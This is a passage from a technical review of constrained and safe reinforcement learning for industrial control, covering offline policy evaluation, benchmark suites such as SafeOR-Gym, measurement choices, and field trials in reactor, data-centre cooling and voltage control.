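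Even when the average cost over several training runs is within the limit, an individual policy can exceed it, which matters because a plant would install only one policy. On one car task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 of the limit over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have produced a policy with about 1.9 times the permitted cost.

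DSRL is also easier for the learner than plant records. A policy that copies its data incurs 3 to 11 times the allowed constraint cost, so the data contain many examples of violations. A policy passes if its average cost over episodes is within the limit, whereas Su and colleagues note that most power-system limits must hold at every instant. Chemingui and colleagues note that very small cost budgets, which are common in industrial process and energy control, are under-studied.

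### What offline evaluation can establish

Before a policy's first use, an engineer can estimate its cost by training a critic only to evaluate that policy, or by reweighting the logged data to match the states and actions the policy would produce. The estimate is most credible where the policy acts as the operators did. If 1,000 independent batches contain no violations, the logged controller's violation rate is below 0.3% per batch with 95% confidence. That bound applies to a new policy only if it behaves like the logged controller, and such a policy would offer little improvement.

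Offline evaluation is therefore more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. A high predicted cost on well-covered states is a good reason to reject a policy. A low predicted cost is weaker evidence if the policy often chooses settings that are rare in the data, so the engineer should also measure how often it does. Past controller changes can be used to test the evaluator. If the plant retuned its PID loops three years ago, the engineer can train the evaluator on the earlier records and check whether it predicts the violation rate that followed. Chemingui and colleagues designed their training method to work without offline evaluation, but the plant still needs a cost estimate before handing over control.

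### Cautious fine-tuning

The existing controller can collect new data to fill some of the gaps. In the online version of Safe-Support Q-learning, the existing controller gathers all the data, with some randomness added, and the learned policy never acts during training. On the reactor, random changes of about 0.1 units of heat would move the temperature by 0.2 degrees and supply the variation that PID records lack.

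The learned policy can then take over within a narrow range around the recorded settings, with a safety filter in place and the old controller as a fallback. If operators never used more than 1 unit, the first trials might allow 1.1. A wrong estimate of the heater's effect would do less harm at 1.1 units than at 3, and the results would show whether it is safe to widen the range. After each stage, the engineer has to retrain the part of the algorithm that detects unfamiliar actions, or it will keep penalizing settings at which the plant has since run safely.

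Evidence for this stage is still limited. The race car trained with SBSRL started from recorded drives but relied on learned models of the car. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, propose separating the learner from a safety mechanism built from data. Keswani and colleagues leave online fine-tuning of FOCAL to future work.

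## Benchmarks and what comparisons of the methods show

Most of the comparisons described so far used simulated robots, many from Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. These suites are a reasonable test of whether a method can keep average cost near a set limit. Their results are weaker evidence about how a method would perform in plants and networks, where constraints interact and one bad decision can rule out good ones hours later.

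### What the robot suites measure

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and Ji and colleagues extended it into Safety-Gymnasium in 2023. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation lists four navigation tasks: reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing objects and moving in circles. The robots range from a point to four-legged machines and must avoid hazards they detect with a simulated lidar. A second group of tasks rewards a robot for moving forward and adds a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit.

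The cost is normally 1 for each step with a violation and 0 otherwise. With the usual budget of 25 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot can spend 2.5% of its time in hazardous areas and still satisfy the constraint. The same rate would allow 12 minutes of overheating in a 480-minute reactor batch, or 25 late packets per thousand.

In the robot benchmarks, entering a hazard usually adds to the cost but doesn't otherwise affect the robot, which can drive through and continue to its goal. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) call such hazards "trespassable" in *GUARD*. In industrial plants and networks, a violation can affect what happens afterwards. An overheated reactor may have lost its catalyst, and a congested link also delays the packets that arrive later. If the hazards are fixed, the robot can also comply by standing still, but a power grid can't leave its generators idle because its customers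 need electricity.

Most of the evidence comes from robot tasks, partly because free software libraries supply these tasks with a separate cost signal and working versions of the main algorithms. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier suites for operations and process control lacked the interface that constrained algorithms need, and typically subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward. A researcher testing CPO on one of those suites would first have to write the cost function, then rerun every competing method.

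### Process and energy suites

The Tennessee Eastman process is a much older test of plant control. James Downs and Ernest Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993 as a simulation of a real plant whose details they had disguised. A reactor turns four gases into two liquid products, and further equipment separates the products and recycles unused gas. Without control, the process drifts until it shuts down. The controller uses 41 measurements to adjust 12 settings, mostly valves, and the simulation includes 20 programmed disturbances.

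Some variables in the Tennessee Eastman process have both an operating limit and a shutdown limit. Reactor pressure, for example, should stay below 2,895 kPa, and the plant shuts down at 3,000 kPa. An engineer could set a budget for time above the operating limit and treat reaching the shutdown limit as a failure that ends the run. Downs and Vogel did not define such costs and budgets, so two studies that use the process may be solving different constrained problems.

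PC-Gym, which Maximilian Bloor and colleagues released in 2024, has smaller process models, including a stirred-tank reactor, an extraction column and a crystalliser. Users can add disturbances and operating limits, and compare a learned policy with a nonlinear MPC that has an exact model. SustainGym covers energy problems such as electric-vehicle charging and data-centre scheduling, but it has only linear and convex constraints, and violating them reduces the reward. None of these suites simulates a communication network.

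### SafeOR-Gym's nine problems

Ramanujam and colleagues built SafeOR-Gym from problems in operations research, the study of how to plan and schedule the use of resources. Each problem has a separate cost signal. Most of the problems are deterministic, so an optimisation solver could find the best reward achievable within all the limits.

The comparison covers eight algorithms: CPO, FOCOPS, P3O, CRPO, Lagrangian versions of TRPO, DDPG and SAC, and SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier. In the table, a method is compliant if its average cost over ten test runs was at most 25. The shortfall is the gap between the best compliant method's reward and the optimal reward.

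| Problem | Decisions | Compliant methods | Best compliant method | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Orders on 11 supply routes for 30 days | 8 | CRPO | 33% |
| Grid storage | Generators and batteries at three sites | 6 | SAC-Lagrangian | 27% |
| Unit commitment | Which of five generators to run each hour | 5 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 11% |
| Grid expansion | New generators and power flows in five regions | 4 | CRPO | 11% |
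| Compressor maintenance | Output and repairs of three compressors | 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 4% |
| Blending | Purchases, sales and flows through four blenders | 0 | None | – |
| Resource-task network | Batch sizes for three production tasks | 0 | None | – |
| State-task network | The same, with tasks assigned to equipment | 0 | None | – |
| Air separation | Hourly production for a week | 0 | None | – |

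Two of the problems have a second version. One adds random compressor failures and the other adds a transmission network. Across the 11 versions, TRPO-Lagrangian complied on seven, CPO on six, CRPO and FOCOPS on five each, P3O on four and SAC-Lagrangian on two. SAC-PID and DDPG-Lagrangian complied only on inventory. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the off-policy methods did badly because they estimated costs from data collected under older policies.

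A policy can satisfy every constraint and still perform poorly. On the inventory problem, all eight methods had zero constraint cost, but their rewards ranged from 7,599 down to −14,387, against an optimum of 11,266. An unusually high reward can be a sign that a policy violates the constraints. On compressor maintenance, FOCOPS earned 6% more reward than the constrained optimum, which was possible only because it broke the limits, with a constraint cost of 616. On grid planning, DDPG-Lagrangian had a reward of −19, far better than the optimum of −268, but a constraint cost of 689,140. Its plan spent almost nothing on equipment and left demand unmet.

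Every method lost money on the two task networks, where the optimum earned 364, and none reduced its constraint cost below 71. The lowest constraint cost on blending was 180, from a policy that earned almost nothing out of a possible 1,800. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these results to constraints that are nonconvex, involve whole-number decisions or link one period to the next. In the resource-task network, for example, the simulator cancels a batch if there is too little material for the minimum size. A slightly larger delivery from an earlier task may change nothing if the material still falls short of that minimum, so the policy gradient gives little indication of how to improve the policy.

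Short training may also have contributed. Training runs took 7 to 22 minutes on the task networks, compared with three to nine hours for unit commitment, so longer runs might have produced better policies.

The budget of 25 also covers different costs in each problem. On compressor maintenance, the cost includes unmet demand and a penalty that grows exponentially with the days left in an interrupted repair. On the task networks, the cost is the number of broken limits plus the size of the simulator's corrections to the policy's actions. CRPO failed on maintenance with a cost of 25.6, which is hardly different from meeting the budget.

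Adding all violations into one cost can hide an increase in violations of one limit when violations of another fall. During training on the blending problem, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian eliminated inventory violations but increasingly broke the rule that a blender cannot fill and empty at the same time. An engineer with two contractual limits would need a separate cost and budget for each.

### Rankings that change with the robot

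Zhao and colleagues compared seven constrained methods on a wider range of robots, including arms and a drone. Every method used TRPO's policy update and the same network size, so differences came mainly from how each method handled the constraint. The target cost was zero, and the baseline was plain TRPO.

The comparison covered three families of methods. The Lagrangian family included an ordinary multiplier, a multiplier network and the barrier method IPO. The second family consisted of CPO and PCPO. The third, called hierarchical in the comparison, corrects actions after the policy has chosen them. It included the linear safety layer and a version that uses a learned cost critic.

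On robot arms, the Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward, while the hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. On legged and other jointed robots, the Lagrangian methods were the safest but earned mediocre reward, and the hierarchical methods had trouble learning safe behavior. CPO and PCPO earned high rewards throughout but were less safe on the more complex robots.

The linear safety layer's one-step prediction worked well on a drone and a three-joint arm, but constraint costs rose sharply on Ant, a four-legged robot whose motion is highly nonlinear. A cooling loop with a few valves and smooth temperature responses is probably more like the arm than Ant, so the layer may be worth trying there.

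The overall safety ranking of the families depends on which tests are included. Zhao and colleagues conclude at one point that hierarchical methods reduce cost better than the other two families, but later, averaging over four test settings, they rank Lagrangian methods as the safest and hierarchical methods last. Family averages also hide differences between methods. IPO, for example, had the worst reward and safety in the Lagrangian group.

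### How the choice of measure changes the winner

Wagner and colleagues scored the same training runs in several ways, so the measures can be compared with everything else held fixed. The table shows which of 11 methods won on Point Goal under each measure. The average cost of a violating run is the average cost over all runs divided by the share of runs with a violation.

| Measure | Winner | Result |
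|---|---|---|
| Average reward | CUP | 7.2 |
| Average cost | C-TRPO | 8.7 |
| Share of runs without a violation | C-TRPO | 88% |
| Average cost of a violating run | SB-TRPO | About 56 |
| Reward, counting violating runs as zero | FOCOPS | 2.2 |
| The same, if at least half of runs have no violation | SB-TRPO | 1.6 |

CUP had the highest reward, but 85% of its runs included a violation. C-TRPO was the safest, with an average reward of −2.5. It violated the limit less often than SB-TRPO, but the runs that did violate it had an average cost of about 72, so an operator who can tolerate brief violations might prefer SB-TRPO.

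The last row uses the condition that Wagner and colleagues chose for their own method's main comparison. FOCOPS would have won if they had required only 30% of runs to be free of violations, and TRPO-Lagrangian would have won at 70%, with a score of 0.09.

Counting violating runs as zero fails when rewards are negative, as does CPQ's treatment of over-budget actions. For example, C-TRPO would have improved its score from −2.2 to 0 by violating the limit in every run. To prevent this, violating runs need a score worse than any safe run could earn.

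When methods perform similarly, a strict cost limit can determine which one ranks first. On CarGoal, where the limit was 25, Belouadah and colleagues counted their method, CSPO, as the winner with a reward of 27.1 and a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian had a higher reward, 27.7, but its cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit. The 95% confidence interval for that cost, 24.8 to 28.8, includes 25, so the experiment does not establish that PPO-Lagrangian violated the limit.

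None of these measures includes violations during training. Zhao and colleagues include them by reporting a cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training. This measure disadvantages hierarchical methods, which spent the first third of training without constraints while they collected data. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often the average cost exceeds the budget and how many rounds of training it takes to recover, but they leave out the first 30% of training, when an untrained policy may do the most damage.

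### Seeds, tuning and missing baselines

A number called the seed determines the random network weights at the start of each training run. Wagner et al. and Belouadah et al. both used five seeds, too few to distinguish methods that perform similarly. On Point Goal, FOCOPS's lead over SB-TRPO was 0.6 (fifth row of the table), about the size of its standard error.

Policies trained with different seeds can also differ greatly, as FOCAL's did on a car task. On the hopping robot, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 58% violation-free runs, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between seeds, so some policies must have been almost always safe and others hardly ever.

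Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which drop the lowest and highest quarters of the results. This keeps one lucky seed from inflating the reported reward, but it can hide a seed that produced an unsafe policy. If five policies had costs of 20, 20, 20, 20 and 100, their mean would be 36, over a budget of 25, but their interquartile mean would be only 20.

Unequal tuning is harder to detect. Wagner and colleagues compared methods at a budget of zero, running the competing methods with their library's default settings. At that budget, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, so its starting value matters much more than usual. The comparison is fair for someone who needs zero violations and plans to use the defaults, but it does not show how the same methods would perform after careful tuning or with the positive budgets most of them were designed for. Raising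 the budget to 15 made the competing methods much less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward.

These robot comparisons also omit the controllers a plant already has, such as a tuned PID controller or MPC, so the best learned policy may still be worse than the controller it would replace. On SafeOR-Gym's inventory problem, for example, Ramanujam and colleagues tried a classical rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level. It earned a reward of 10,949, within 3% of the optimum and 44% more than the best learned policy. They don't report the rule's constraint cost, so the comparison assumes that the rule also respected the limits.

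The solver has an exact model and knows future demand, so its optimum shows how much reward is available. A real MPC with an imperfect model would earn less. The Tennessee Eastman process has a more realistic baseline, the complete scheme of conventional feedback loops that Lawrence Ricker published for it in 1996.

### What to ask of a claimed best result

An engineer considering a method reported to outperform the state of the art should first convert its budget into the terms of the plant or network. Meeting a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps does not show that a method can meet an SLA that allows one late packet in 1,000. If the limit is on bad runs rather than the average, the engineer needs the share of violating runs and the worst costs for each trained policy separately.

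Engineers should convert the number of training steps to plant time in the same way. At one step per minute, the 20 million steps used to train each of Wagner and colleagues' policies would take 38 years, so such a result is only useful to a plant with a good simulator. For a controller that will learn on the equipment, the engineer should ask how much training it needs in total, including any warm-up or data collection.

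The test task may also differ from the intended use in ways that matter, such as whether a violation has lasting effects, whether actions take effect after a delay, and whether the controller has to make on-off decisions. A method tested only on steering robots around hazards has not been tested under the conditions in which all eight algorithms failed on SafeOR-Gym's production schedules.

An engineer can often learn the most by asking for a rerun on their own simulator, with the existing controller included. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, and the engineer should fix the budget, the measure and the pass mark before seeing any results. If the existing PID controller or ordering rule performs best, the comparison has used only some computing time.

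## Process plants, cooling systems and power grids

The strongest field evidence for learned controllers comes from cooling buildings and data centres, where a brief constraint violation usually leaves some water or air slightly too warm. Results for chemical reactors and voltage control come mostly from simulation. Several of the best-known field systems also learn a model of the equipment, so they are better evidence for learning from plant data in general than for model-free methods.

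### Safety margins for batch reactors

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, developed a method that limits the share of batches with a violation, instead of the average cost. The controller has to look ahead, because an early action can make a later violation unavoidable. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit at step $t$, with negative values inside the limit. The method labels each action with the worst value from that step to the end of the batch:

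$$\hat{g}_t = \max_{t' \ge t} g_{t'}.$$

Suppose the limit is 420 K and the temperatures at the last four steps are 410, 416, 422 and 405 K. The values of $g$ are −10, −4, 2 and −15, so the labels are 2, 2, 2 and −15. The first action counts as leading to a violation of 2 K, although the temperature was still 10 K below the limit.

Training repeats three steps.

1. Simulate 100 batches, mostly with the actions that look best so far and sometimes with random ones.
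2. For every action, record the reward that followed and the label $\hat{g}$ for each limit.
3. Train one network, $Q$, to predict the reward, and a separate network for each limit, $G_j$, to predict its label.

There is no policy network. At each decision, a search algorithm looks for the action that solves

$$\max_a\; Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(s,a) + b_j \le 0 \;\text{ for every limit } j.$$

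The safety margin $b_j$, which process engineers call a backoff, makes the controller aim inside the true limit. After training, Pan and colleagues simulated 1,000 batches, counted how many stayed within the limits, and adjusted the margins until the share reached its target. They used Broyden's method, which estimates from earlier trials how the share changes with the margins. If a margin of 2 K kept 90% of batches within the limit and 4 K kept 96%, the next trial would use 5 K to reach a target of 99%.

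Pan and colleagues tested the controller on two simulated processes. In the first, cyanobacteria produce a pigment over 240 hours. The controller observes the concentrations of biomass, nitrate and pigment, and sets the light and the nitrate feed every 20 hours. The reward is the final pigment concentration, and the limits apply to the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass. In the second process, a reactor runs for four hours. The controller observes three concentrations, the temperature and the volume, and sets the feed and the cooling-jacket temperature every 24 minutes. The reward is the amount of product, and the limits are 420 K and 800 litres.

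The reaction parameters varied randomly between batches. The baseline was a nonlinear MPC that planned with their average values.

| Controller | Pigment: batches in violation | Pigment: final concentration | Reactor: batches in violation | Reactor: final product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with margins | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| Learned, without margins | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| Nonlinear MPC | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

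The margins reduced pigment output by 2% and the reactor's product by 22%. They brought violations close to the targets of 1% and 10%. However, the 420 K limit is a safety limit, and a plant could hardly accept breaking it in one batch out of eleven. The estimates also come from 400 test batches, so the 1% figure represents about four violations, and the true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

The comparison with MPC mostly shows the value of leaving a margin below the limit. An MPC that plans with average parameters often aims exactly at the limit. If the peak temperature varies around the plan with a standard deviation of 3 K, aiming at the 420 K limit exceeds it in half of all batches, while aiming at 413 K exceeds it in about 1%. An engineer could give the MPC the same margin, and Pan and colleagues took the idea partly from earlier research on MPC under uncertainty. Their learned controller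 chose each reactor action in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the MPC, which makes no practical difference when decisions are 24 minutes apart.

The learning rule is model-free, but the project depended on a simulator. Training for the pigment process used 200,000 batches, which would take about 5,500 years on one plant. Training also began with negative margins, which loosened the nitrate limit from 800 to 1,300 mg/L so that the learner could explore. The final margins are only right for the amount of variation in the simulator, so more than 1% of batches will break a limit if the real parameters vary more.

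### Later work on batches and supply chains

Later simulation studies tried to reduce the data requirement and make better use of existing controllers. Bloor and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning that replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model suited to small datasets. This version learned from fewer samples than a standard deep Q-network. Byun and colleagues used PPO to train controllers that optimise a batch while probing the process to identify its unknown parameters. With better parameter estimates, a controller can run closer to a limit than it could with a fixed margin, which has to cover every plausible parameter value.

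Other designs use MPC to enforce the limits. In one, a learned policy chooses an economic schedule and an MPC carries it out within those limits. Zhang and Li used reinforcement learning to update the parameters of an MPC's model as conditions changed, for example when a catalyst lost activity. Both designs keep the limits explicit, but they lose the main advantage of model-free control because someone still has to build the model.

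In supply chains, a controller typically observes stocks and outstanding orders, then chooses order quantities to maximize profit within limits on storage or transport. The inventory studies described earlier, in which a CVaR constraint improved the worst cases, also used simulations.

### Two live trials in cooling

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials of BCOOLER, a learned controller that DeepMind and Google developed. In partnership with Trane, a supplier of building controls, they used it to run the central chiller plants of two large sites. Few learned controllers had run real building equipment by then, and the exceptions the paper lists controlled one office room, one floor of an office building, and the hot water in 20 houses. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization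 Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, later used a learned controller to run the air-cooling units in two server rooms. Both this controller and BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes.

| | BCOOLER | Server-room controller |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live: a university and a mixed-use commercial building | Live: a commercial data centre in China |
| Observations | 50 readings, such as water temperatures and flows | About 80 readings, such as air temperatures and server power |
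| Actions | 12 settings for chillers, pumps and cooling towers | Fan speed and water valve of up to 11 units |
| Reward | Minus the plant's energy use | Weighted penalties for fan speed, valve opening and heat |
| Limits | 59 on actions, 24 on sensor readings | Cold-aisle temperature of 25 °C, and a limit on each unit's outlet air |
| Baseline | Rule-based controller | A PID controller on each unit |
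| Reported saving | About 9% and 13% | 14–21% |

### How BCOOLER enforced comfort limits

A chiller plant cools water, which other equipment uses to cool the rooms. BCOOLER therefore protected comfort indirectly, through limits that the building managers set on plant readings. One limit kept the supply water at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). Every five minutes, the controller worked through four steps.

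1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading.
3. It discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation across the networks exceeded any limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one.

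If the networks predicted a supply temperature of 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total of 44.9 would pass. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the total would be 45.2 and the controller would discard the combination.

BCOOLER is model-free in the narrow sense that its networks predict energy use and a few extreme readings, but not the complete next state. However, those predictions serve much the same purpose as a short-range model when it enforces limits.

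The test in step 3 cannot detect an error that all ten networks share, and early versions had such an error. The rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the actions but still predicted those records accurately. Luo and colleagues fixed this by selecting the inputs carefully and testing the networks against known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low load. They also trained only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

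A hand-written rule based on engineering knowledge chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes. The building management system could modify unsafe actions. The rule-based controller took back control if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action.

BCOOLER sometimes found no permitted action because the limits conflicted. Managers had never had to write down every limit before, and some of the limits they first wrote were so tight that the existing rule-based controller broke them too. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find and relax these. BCOOLER saved energy, but even after these changes it broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the rule-based controller did.

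### What the BCOOLER trials established

Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rule-based controller running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Weather or occupancy is therefore unlikely to explain the savings of 9% and 13%. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so the savings relative to a typical plant might be larger.

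The savings might be smaller in a hot climate, because BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity and the controller had more freedom. Both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons.

It is also unclear how much of the saving required learning. BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the cooling towers produce colder water, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers. The rule-based controller had used a fixed setpoint for the water temperature, so an engineer could probably get part of this saving with a better rule. Luo and colleagues could not test the system's components separately because each variant would have needed its own long trial.

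### The server-room controller

Zhan and colleagues did not use a CMDP. Their reward includes a penalty that rises smoothly as a cold-aisle temperature $T$ approaches and passes the threshold of 25 °C:

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,T-25}\big).$$

Before weighting, the penalty is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh a violation. Zhan and colleagues checked this risk on a hardware testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Multiplying the penalty's weight by five or ten had little effect on energy use, and the temperature stayed below its limit with the original weight and both larger ones.

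The controller first uses 15 to 20 months of records to learn a model of how heat moves through the room, so it is not model-free. It then trains its critic with the model's internal representation of states and actions. The policy needs no planning during operation. Much of its advantage over separate PID controllers probably comes from coordinating the units. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use a quarter of the power of one at full speed.

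The reported saving of 14–21% is a reduction in the energy used by the air-cooling units per unit of server energy. This ratio fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% in one room and from 6.0% to 4.9% in the other, so the controller saved about 1 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers used.

The ratio leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some of the work to the chillers. In a two-day comparison in each room, the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water barely changed. These readings suggest that little work shifted, but they don't measure the chillers' electricity use.

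The savings of 20% and 21% also come from comparing runs in October and November with two PID days in May. Over three days in the same week of May, with only four units under learned control, the savings were 14–18%, so the lower range is better supported. In a longer test in one room, the learned controller ran for 14 days and the PID controllers for the next 14. The learned controller used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

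Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in about 2,000 hours of live operation. This is a good record for a production site, but if violations occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence limit is still 13 a year.

### The 40% claim for Google's data centres

In 2016, Evans and Gao reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at Google's data centres by 40%. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, note that critics later faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Without a reproducible result, it is hard to judge how much of the 40% came from the neural networks rather than the weather, the servers' workload or a poorly tuned starting point.

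Jadhav and Liu say only that the 2016 system used neural networks to make recommendations, which need not involve reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres by 2018. If BCOOLER counts as reinforcement learning, the 2018 system probably does too, but the recommendations behind the 2016 figure may not.

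The 2018 system acted on the equipment directly. Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* describes it as safe and dependable, with consistent energy savings. The operator's own account is weaker evidence than BCOOLER's alternating-day trials.

A better-documented result from Google used MPC, a model-based method. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to data from a live server floor and safely regulated the floor's temperatures and airflow after a few hours of exploration. Their controller was more efficient than the existing PID controllers, and Jadhav and Liu put the cost reduction at 17.9%.

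These percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because they apply to different equipment. BCOOLER's figures cover whole chiller plants, whereas those of Zhan and colleagues cover only the units inside the server room. The energy saved also depends on how much cooling uses. If cooling used 10 kWh for every 100 kWh of server energy, a 40% cut would save 4 kWh. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, cite a review in which reported savings ranged from 2% to 89% for machine learning and from 5% to 90% for simple heuristics. Of the 28 data-centre control studies they classified from abstracts, 18 used only simulation and five involved physical hardware or a production site.

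### Voltage control as a constrained problem

On a power distribution network, rooftop solar panels can push the voltage too high at noon, and household demand can pull it too low in the evening. The inverters that connect the panels to the grid can help by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy but changes the voltage. A typical controller observes voltages, loads and solar output at each network node, and its action is the reactive power $q_j$ of each inverter $j$. The reward is minus the energy lost in the lines, $L_t$:

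$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\gamma^t L_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.95 \le v_{i,t} \le 1.05, \qquad |q_{j,t}| \le \sqrt{S_j^2 - p_{j,t}^2}.$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is the voltage at node $i$ as a multiple of its nominal value, which engineers call "per unit". The second limit is explicit, since it depends only on the inverter's capacity $S_j$ and its present solar output $p_{j,t}$. The voltage limit is implicit if the controller has no network model. Its cost can be the total distance outside the band:

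$$c_t = \sum_i \big[\max(0,\, v_{i,t} - 1.05) + \max(0,\, 0.95 - v_{i,t})\big].$$

Limiting the average of this cost would be a poor substitute for a per-step limit, because a node at 1.10 for one hour a day would have an average excess of only about 0.002.

One line with a solar plant at its end shows how losses and voltage interact. Suppose the plant has a capacity of 1 MVA and the line's resistance and reactance are both 0.1 per unit. If the plant site sends $p$ megawatts and $q$ megavars into the line, then approximately

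$$v \approx 1 + 0.1p + 0.1q, \qquad L \approx 0.1\,(p^2 + q^2).$$

| Situation | Inverter's reactive power | Voltage | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, sending 0.8 MW | None | 1.08 | 64 kW |
| Noon, sending 0.8 MW | Absorbs 0.3 Mvar | 1.05 | 73 kW |
| Evening, drawing 0.5 MW and 0.2 Mvar | None | 0.93 | 29 kW |
| Evening, drawing 0.5 MW and 0.2 Mvar | Supplies 0.2 Mvar | 0.95 | 25 kW |

In the evening, the same action reduces losses and corrects the voltage. At noon the two goals conflict, and a learner rewarded only for low losses would leave the voltage at 1.08. The inverter has enough capacity to prevent this, since it can absorb up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ Mvar.

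A linear safety layer suits this problem better than it suits a legged robot, because voltage responds almost linearly to reactive power. The layer still needs a margin, since the exact power-flow equations give an evening voltage of 0.946 in the last row, slightly below the limit, while the approximation gives 0.95.

Inverter control also involves little long-term planning, because the reactive power chosen now has almost no effect on the network an hour later. With an accurate network model, a utility can solve a separate optimisation problem at each moment, known as optimal power flow. Planning becomes more important when the network has batteries or transformers that can switch only a limited number of times a day.

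### Simulated grids and working power plants

In 2019, Wang, Yu and colleagues introduced a constrained version of SAC for voltage control. It adjusts transformer settings and capacitor banks, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the voltage limits. It is model-free and was designed for utilities whose network models are incomplete or inaccurate. In simulations of standard test networks, it outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods and, on a large network, conventional optimisation as well.

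In 2021, Wang, Xu and colleagues released a simulation in which a separate learner sets each solar inverter's reactive power. The goal is to keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward includes this limit as a penalty, so an engineer would have to choose the penalty's weight.

Controllers still rarely learn on real grid equipment, but offline training avoids experiments on the grid and has already led to live use in power stations. Zhan was also lead author of a 2022 study of DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion in coal-fired power plants. It observes plant sensor readings, controls fuel and air, and is rewarded for efficient combustion within operating limits. The system went into use at four plants in China, and live tests showed improved combustion efficiency.

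DeepThermal learns a simulator of the combustion process from plant records, then trains its policy on both recorded and simulated data, so it is not model-free. Like the server-room controller, it is evidence that policies trained offline can run real equipment. But improving a boiler's efficiency does not show that a learned controller could keep voltages within limits across a grid, where a mistake at one node can affect many customers.

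### Where MPC is the better choice

Comparisons in which specialists clearly tuned both the learned controller and the MPC are hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reports that model-free learning in a simulated data centre achieved a 22% improvement over the model-based controller built into the EnergyPlus simulator. A specialist might have been able to improve that controller. In the study by Pan and colleagues, only the learned controller had a safety margin.

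Zhan and colleagues compared controllers on their hardware testbed, with the MPC design of Lazic and colleagues as one baseline. Each method controlled the cooling for six hours at low, medium and high server load, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Zhan and colleagues' learned controller never exceeded the limit and was the most energy-efficient. This is useful evidence that a learned controller can compete with MPC on real equipment, but the task involved only one cooling unit and one setpoint. Six-hour runs are too short to compare rates of rare violations.

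A fairer test would tune both controllers to the same violation rate, using the same data and similar engineering time, and then compare their energy use or yield over several months. Until such tests exist, the choice between them depends mainly on how good a model the plant has.

An optimiser with a good model can save a lot of energy in cooling systems. Jadhav and Liu built a physics-based digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system and checked it against a year of measurements, with errors below 2.7%. They found that the pumps were moving 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. Pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so halving the flow would cut it by nearly 90%. In simulation, optimising the flow alone saved 20.4% of the energy. Optimising the water temperature as well saved 30.1%, or 27.8% with limits on how quickly equipment could change its settings.

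The optimiser did not need to explore, and it treated the temperature limits as explicit constraints. But Jadhav and Liu used the same equations to choose the settings and to predict the savings, so any error in the equations affects both, and savings on the real system may be smaller.

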